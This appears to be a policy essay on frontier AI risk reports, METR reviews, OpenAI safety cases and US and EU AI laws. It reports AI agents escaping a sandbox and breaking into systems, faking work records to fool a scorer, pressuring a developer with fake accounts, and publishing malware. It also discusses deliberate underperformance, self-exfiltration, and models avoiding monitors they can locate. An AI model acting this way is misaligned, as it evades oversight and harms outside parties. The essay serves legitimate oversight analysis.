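Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models did have strong covert abilities. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that models lack these abilities. In that case, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 0.1%, and safeguards would fail to stop it 10% of the time. If models do have covert abilities, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 5%, and safeguards would fail 80% of the time. The total chance of severe misalignment that nobody stops is

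0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41%.

Almost 98% of this risk comes from the one case in ten in which the claim about covert abilities is wrong. Averaging each quantity separately gives a 0.59% chance of misalignment and a 17% chance that safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives 0.10%, about a quarter of the true figure, because misalignment and safeguard failure are both more likely when the claim is wrong. An estimate of the whole risk therefore needs to start with how likely the claim is to be wrong.

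Anthropic's own disclosures give some reason to doubt its case for relying on models' written reasoning and on monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, the August report reveals that training had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders, which could teach a model to write reasoning that graders score highly. The report also describes one instance of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing these facts.

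Business Standard reports that Anthropic also thinks its models may know more about how they are overseen than its researchers believe. The company wants some of its safety arguments not to depend on realistic tests, and gives monitoring during deployment as an example. Monitoring would help with a model that behaves well only in tests, unless the model also knows where the monitors are.

Mowshowitz is also unconvinced that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. A model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain, and those are the situations where misbehaviour would matter most.

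### Harm that people can undo and harm they cannot

Anthropic treats three kinds of threat from models inside the company differently.

For most reversible threats, it argues that a model would have to try many times, that many of these attempts would happen where a monitor could see them, that the monitor would catch at least one, and that staff would then fix the problem. Suppose a model must act 20 times, half of its actions are on monitored systems, and the monitor catches 30% of what it sees. Each action then has a 15% chance of exposing the model, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

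1 − 0.85<sup>20</sup> ≈ 96%.

If the model could tell which systems had monitors and avoid them, the chance would be zero.

The same monitoring would have only a 15% chance of catching a single irreversible act, and might catch it too late. Anthropic therefore makes a separate argument for irreversible threats, focusing on a model that copies itself out of the company and one that runs unnoticed inside it for a long time. It thinks its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm in both cases. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from escaping. His objection seems strong, because the limits of current models are a poor reason to be confident about their successors.

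Anthropic argues that deliberate underperformance across many safety projects probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe by itself and that staff might catch it. Mowshowitz agrees that staff would probably catch conscious underperformance over time. He is less confident that they would notice a model that lacks the motivation to do a task well, although he doubts that the effect is large enough yet to be a serious problem.

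The company is less confident that harm will be prevented when customers use its models, rating this only "somewhat likely". But it thinks such harm is less likely to arise, because customers use the models less and with more caution.

Anthropic's record shows why the monitoring step needs more evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine during a test in January 2026. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low, unaware of the break-in, which it discovered only in August. The incident was small, and monitoring of tests may have been worse than monitoring of staff use. Still, a company that cites a lack of observed incidents as evidence of safety needs to show that it was monitoring where incidents could occur.

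Anthropic also published its August argument before it had reviewed the records of the British government test in which Mythos 5 acted against real people. Its claim that known misalignment does little harm therefore did not account for one of the most worrying known cases.

### What METR accepted and what it disputed

METR reviewed Anthropic's October 2025 sabotage risk report and agreed with its rating of the risk, though not with all of its reasoning (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR had access to redacted and unredacted drafts and to other material, and Anthropic also asked it to say whether the redactions were appropriate.

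METR again saw an unredacted report for Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it finds several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR disagreed mainly with the alignment assessment, which the model might have recognised as a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended closer study of evaluation awareness and of models that disguise misaligned reasoning.

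METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but nobody could have had it before release. If outside reviewers need such evidence to be confident, they cannot be as confident about a more capable model that has not been released.

METR did two reviews of Anthropic's August report, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,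 Mowshowitz summarises METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more evidence, including extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement can matter even though both sides consider the present risk low, because crossing the threshold is supposed to prompt the company to prepare for higher risk.

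METR had greater access, but readers can't see most of the evidence that it found most informative. Anthropic redacted this evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside that review, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important redactions existed, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

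METR has therefore accepted Anthropic's overall rating each time while disputing some of the support for it. Agreement from a critical reviewer is meaningful, but METR's judgement is not independent of Anthropic's, because METR relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had collected and chosen to share. Anthropic has since agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, and may ask for redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as user data and model architecture.

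### Do eight pathways cover the danger?

Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that little risk remains outside the eight sabotage pathways described earlier. Incidents involving its models can test this claim. Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, Opus 4.7 deleted a stranger's account, and in the British test Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. None of these incidents involved a model corrupting safety research, influencing a later model, copying itself, hiding inside Anthropic, or interfering with another AI developer or a government.

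These incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating, so it evidently considers them informative about larger dangers, even though none was a catastrophe and it wrote the list for catastrophes. The list also concentrates on intentional harm. Mowshowitz notes that the August threat model excludes honest mistakes such as sloppy code. It would therefore exclude the cloud outage in which an agent misjudges a setting, however large the losses.

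An outside team could test the list by drawing up its own without seeing Anthropic's. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. If the outsiders found ten pathways and four were also among Anthropic's eight, the estimated total would be

8 × 10 / 4 = 20.

The two teams would have found 14 between them, so about six would still be missing. If all eight of Anthropic's pathways appeared on the outsiders' list, the estimated total would be ten, with none missing. The method would probably underestimate the total, because safety researchers read the same papers and tend to think of the same dangers. It also doesn't estimate how likely each pathway is. Even so, it would be better evidence than the developer's statement that it couldn't think of anything else.

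### OpenAI's safety cases and delayed models

Critics can attack individual claims in Anthropic's 186-page report. OpenAI's main public account, from November 2026, instead describes how the company reviews a model before each new stage. OpenAI says that its safety-case process requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and that this slows releases.

OpenAI doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Requiring an investigation is useful because an incident may disprove assumptions in the existing safety case.

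On September 20, 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet addresses and got limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from models in research within 35 seconds of an order. At about the same time, OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns, the Otago Daily Times reported.

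These decisions are better evidence than a promise to be careful, since the company gives something up with each delay. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. In July, OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led staff to them, so a faster switch would have saved very little of that time. The September incident shows that isolation could still fail two months after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI noticed the problem and stopped work, so the incident doesn't show that the safety-case process failed.

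Outsiders have limited ways to check the process. One of OpenAI's new assessors, Transluce, will see safety-case documents and examine the quality of the alignment tests, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They could therefore miss, for example, that staff had switched off a monitor described in a safety case.

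The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety-case review before external release once a model reaches a "critical capability level". It extends the review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Tying reviews to capability saves effort on weaker models, but it depends on the capability judgements that Anthropic found difficult and subjective. OpenAI reviews a model as it moves between stages, while Anthropic assesses its models together every few months. A developer could combine these triggers, because a model may become dangerous by gaining an ability, getting new access or working alongside other models.

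### Are companies' published frameworks complete?

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a capability threshold for pausing development, and a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

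The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document could score badly. They also depend on the choice of criteria, and two of the assessors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, helped write the papers on risk modelling described earlier. But the three common gaps are easy to recognise in later documents. Anthropic still expresses its overall judgement as "low" or "very low", and its search for unknown risks still relies largely on its own list of pathways.

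Companies have revised their frameworks since then, and not every change has made them stricter. Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy added risk reports every three to six months, which have given outsiders far more to examine. The policy also dropped the company's earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version a plan of action instead of a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic promises only to work towards regular public reviews of the whole report by outsiders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not.

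OpenAI's May 2026 framework covers models that the company has released externally. It applies to internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI's November process requires a review before any internal deployment, so the company's practice may now be stricter than the framework.

A company can also satisfy a framework by changing its terms. Between February and August, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. The new wording is more specific, which can make a threshold easier to check. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes have good reason to relax a rule, but he wants them to honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, since a company under pressure to release a model can usually find a reason the rule should not apply.

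## Do present laws require the checks that these pathways call for?

Anthropic was free to drop its earlier commitments to slow down because it had made them voluntarily. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a code of practice in the European Union, now put some outside pressure on what developers promise. Such rules can require a developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages risk, assess a particular model and report the result, submit to an audit, or get permission before going ahead. All three states require frameworks and reports, but only Illinois requires an audit, and none requires official approval of a model.

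### What each set of rules demands

The table draws on AGORA's copy of California's SB 53; the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315); and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
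|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the regulator |
| Assessment of a new model | Summary published by release | Summary published by release | Summary published by release | Report to the regulator, normally by release |
| Internal use | Regular summaries to the state | Regular summaries to the state | Regular summaries to the state | Assessment during development of models for the EU market |
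| Outside check | Developer discloses any | Developer discloses any | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Approval before release | No | No | No | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

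The strictest state duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

Under the state laws, a developer may publish its risk summary when it releases the model, which leaves nobody outside the company time to read the summary and object before release. The developer must follow its own framework, and a state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. But the developer can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so California can enforce a commitment only while it remains in the framework.

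One New York rule resembles a licence in that it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but no safety information. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

The EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under the Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the three states has such a strong power under these laws, but the Commission would use it after release.

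AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends required transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 similarly, as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices, and the state gathers enough information to check their claims. This is a reasonable plan if the state actually receives that information, so the reporting rules matter a great deal.

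### Internal use and loss of control in the statutes

All three state laws define deployment as external release, but they also address internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", though the laws don't define "extensively".

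Developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer may choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it. The summaries are exempt from public records laws. A model could go from first internal use to public release between two summaries. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

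The laws treat a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk if it could cause enough deaths or damage. Developers must also report loss of control as a "critical safety incident", but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies when somebody steals a model's weights or the model sends them out. This leaves a serious gap, because a model could copy itself to outside computers and hurt nobody at first, and its developer would have no duty to report the escape unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that met a separate test. The EU code, by contrast, calls for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

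The laws fit some accident pathways better than others. Their provisions on getting around oversight are relevant to sabotage, and those on protecting unreleased weights are relevant to escape. But no state requires anyone to check a model's isolation before a dangerous test, when that check would be most useful. The laws are poorly suited to harm across many systems because their definition of catastrophic risk depends on a single incident. That would exclude, for example, a society slowly forgetting how to run its power grids. Malfunctions in hospitals or power plants are mostly a matter for those industries' regulators.

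### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first big test of the reporting rules. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The office later said the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

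SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

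The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could apply. That clause excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion probably doesn't cover OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure whether models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive the company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took the clause to mean that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that.

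It is harder to decide whether the agents' conduct met the rest of the clause. They took administrator control of an internal service, and some faked steps in the records of their work. But METR's investigators found that the faked steps were meant to fool an automatic scorer, and saw no sign of an attempt to deceive people. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that cheating a scorer is not subverting the company's monitoring. A lawyer for the state could reply that the company relied on the same records to see what its agents were doing. They would also have to argue about whether the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic raised its risk rating after that summer's incidents, which is some evidence that the episode did show this. Snow's reading is a defensible interpretation of the statute, but not the only possible one.

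New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines but use the same four categories, so the break-in would have been no more reportable there. If the laws defined incidents more broadly, the deadline could have mattered. OpenAI staff noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet. If that had counted as an incident, California's 15 days would have run out in mid-June, almost a month before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If the duty to report had begun with the security alert of June 27, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30 and a 15-day deadline on July 12, in the middle of the attack. A report would have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to ask why the test was still running, though it would not have stopped the agents by itself.

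Legislators had considered broader definitions. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late changes to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. The original RAISE bill, on the New York State Senate's website, covered certain incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including some autonomous behaviour by a model. That wording would have fit the break-in much better, although a company could still have disputed how much the risk had increased.

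Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the weeks in which agents attacked only OpenAI's own systems, which gave the best chance of preventing the break-in. A duty to report near-misses, as three federal agencies recommend, would be more useful.

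New York may not need another law to make this change. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. The Act allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety. Companies might challenge a rule that went far beyond the Act's definition of an incident.

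Whistleblowers could fill part of the gap, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law doesn't protect them. Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, though the law firm presents Illinois's channel as an advance on California's. The special protections in both laws cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary network engineer who noticed agents probing the company's systems might have to rely on more general laws.

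### Illinois requires an audit and California regulates auditors

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements for its framework. The Illinois General Assembly's published version of the bill gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit results within 30 days.

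An auditor asking those questions at OpenAI in spring 2026 might have found that nobody was clearly responsible for stopping a dangerous test. But a company with a modest framework would pass this audit more easily, as it would any compliance audit. A yearly audit would also be too infrequent to examine each new model before staff used it.

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that the laws regulate who may carry out audits but don't require any developer to have one. Auditors must register with the state and may not review their own earlier work. They can also seek a higher, voluntary credential. Developers still have some reason to pay for an audit, because it can reduce their legal liability. Nine days after signing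 the laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the new system and raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside AI companies and creating an "off switch" that the government could verify.

Illinois requires audits, which California does not, but it lacks California's register of auditors. The two systems would work better together than either does alone.

### Does the federal government already license models?

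A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

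"Licensing" is arguably the wrong word, because a licence normally means that a company must apply and may not act until it gets an answer, and the order creates no such duty. Yet a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to ask first. The arrangement seems to have much of the force of licensing without its usual protections, such as published criteria. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials check for accident risks at all.

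The dates also show that controlling release has limits. Anthropic's models were still off the market on June 27, the day of the security alert about OpenAI's internal test. Export controls on finished products did not stop that test.

### The September 2026 pledge

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of protection:

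1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outsider assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord covers training, so it applies earlier than an ordinary pre-release check. The board committee is also a sensible addition, since OpenAI's on-call staff advised continuing a test that a more senior person might have stopped. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will use.

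State law might give parts of the accord some legal force. If a company wrote the four layers into its published framework, California could fine it for not following them, but the company could avoid that risk by leaving the layers out.

Three weeks earlier, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws had asked companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development and have outsiders verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The accord includes outside auditors but does not limit the pace of development.

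### Amodei's plan for slowing the frontier

Dario Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, thinks voluntary measures are not enough, though he opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

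These proposals match the pathways better than any present law does. The power to block training would apply before a model could escape. The wait addresses AI research that outruns checking, because a safety team that needs six weeks to examine a model would have time to finish. But the wait would help little if nobody used it to examine the model.

The effect of the wait would depend largely on how the law defined "much stronger". Suppose the wait applied only when a model was at least twice as capable as the one before it, by some agreed measure. A laboratory that improved its models by 10% at a time would never have to wait, although its eighth new version would be more than twice as capable as the original (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The law could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that had completed the wait. Researchers would still need to agree on the measure, and companies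 would have a reason to understate their progress.

Officials deciding whether to block training would face a different difficulty, because they would have to judge a model before it existed, using forecasts and what they knew about the company's safeguards. They could more easily block a training run for poor isolation than for the goals the finished model might have.

### Is this regulatory capture?

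David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. The suspicion is understandable, because the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and a joint slowdown could help the leading companies stay ahead.

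AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a September newsletter article, makes the argument more fully. It points out that audits, resident evaluators and federal assessments require lawyers and compliance staff, which large companies can afford more easily than developers of open-weight models. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for instance, it would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. AI Central also objects that none of the proposed remedies addresses the poor engineering behind the Hugging Face break-in, such as a weak sandbox.

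Cost is a good reason to exempt small developers, and the state laws already exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. The claim about engineering is overstated. OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 includes stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls. Outside evaluators have also found technical faults, including an exploit that could have hidden agents' actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

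People other than the companies are also asking for rules. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies have signed a letter about slowing development. Some of the suspicion remains, because Mission Local reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, has received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees while running for Congress.

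A company's motive doesn't determine whether its proposal would prevent accidents. A requirement to isolate dangerous tests would be useful even if Anthropic hoped to profit from it. Regulatory capture is a bigger worry where a rule leaves the details to people the industry chooses, or makes every developer buy a service that only the largest can afford.

### Approval, audits or examiners in residence?

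In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) compare AI with food and medicines, where governments don't let manufacturers be the only judges of safety. They want governments, universities and civil society to help decide how much risk is intolerable, with a margin of safety for uncertainty, rather than only test models against limits companies set.

Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which pays for trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the results justify selling the drug. The FDA also has a check before a new drug is first tested in people, which AI debates often overlook. The company must normally submit its plans and wait 30 days, and the FDA can stop the trial. A similar rule for AI would apply before a dangerous test or the first internal use of a model, which is when the sabotage and escape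 pathways call for a check.

The comparison with drug approval is weaker in other ways. A drug stays the same after approval, while a developer may change its model every few weeks and customers can give it new tools. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, whereas patients don't alter their biology because they suspect they are in a trial. An AI regulator that demanded proof of safety would have to rely on present tests, with all their problems, and might end up refusing every model or approving those with the most paperwork.

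Audits need less agreement about what makes a model safe, because the auditor can compare a company's conduct with a written rule. Examiners who work inside the company can also notice problems that no rule anticipated, and can see a test go wrong while there is still time to stop it. American bank regulators already keep examiners at the largest banks. But after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses without doing enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Similarly, an examiner at OpenAI on June 27 would have needed the authority to stop the test, or a direct line to someone who had it.

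For sabotage and escape, resident examiners with that authority look more promising than approval of each finished model. Approval makes more sense for an irreversible step such as publishing a powerful model's weights, because the regulator has one clear decision to make and cannot correct it later.

It is hard to keep auditors independent under any of these arrangements. The Illinois bill forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again. A state could instead assign the auditors and charge developers for them. New York and Illinois already plan to divide the cost of administering their laws among large developers, and could collect the auditors' fees the same way.

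Expertise may be scarcer than money. The careers of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* suggest how small the field is. One author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives SB 53 reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Regulators need people who understand how these companies work, and many of those people have worked for one or may want to. California's AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the developer within the past 12 months. A waiting period before examiners could join a developer would also protect their independence, but it would make the job harder to fill.
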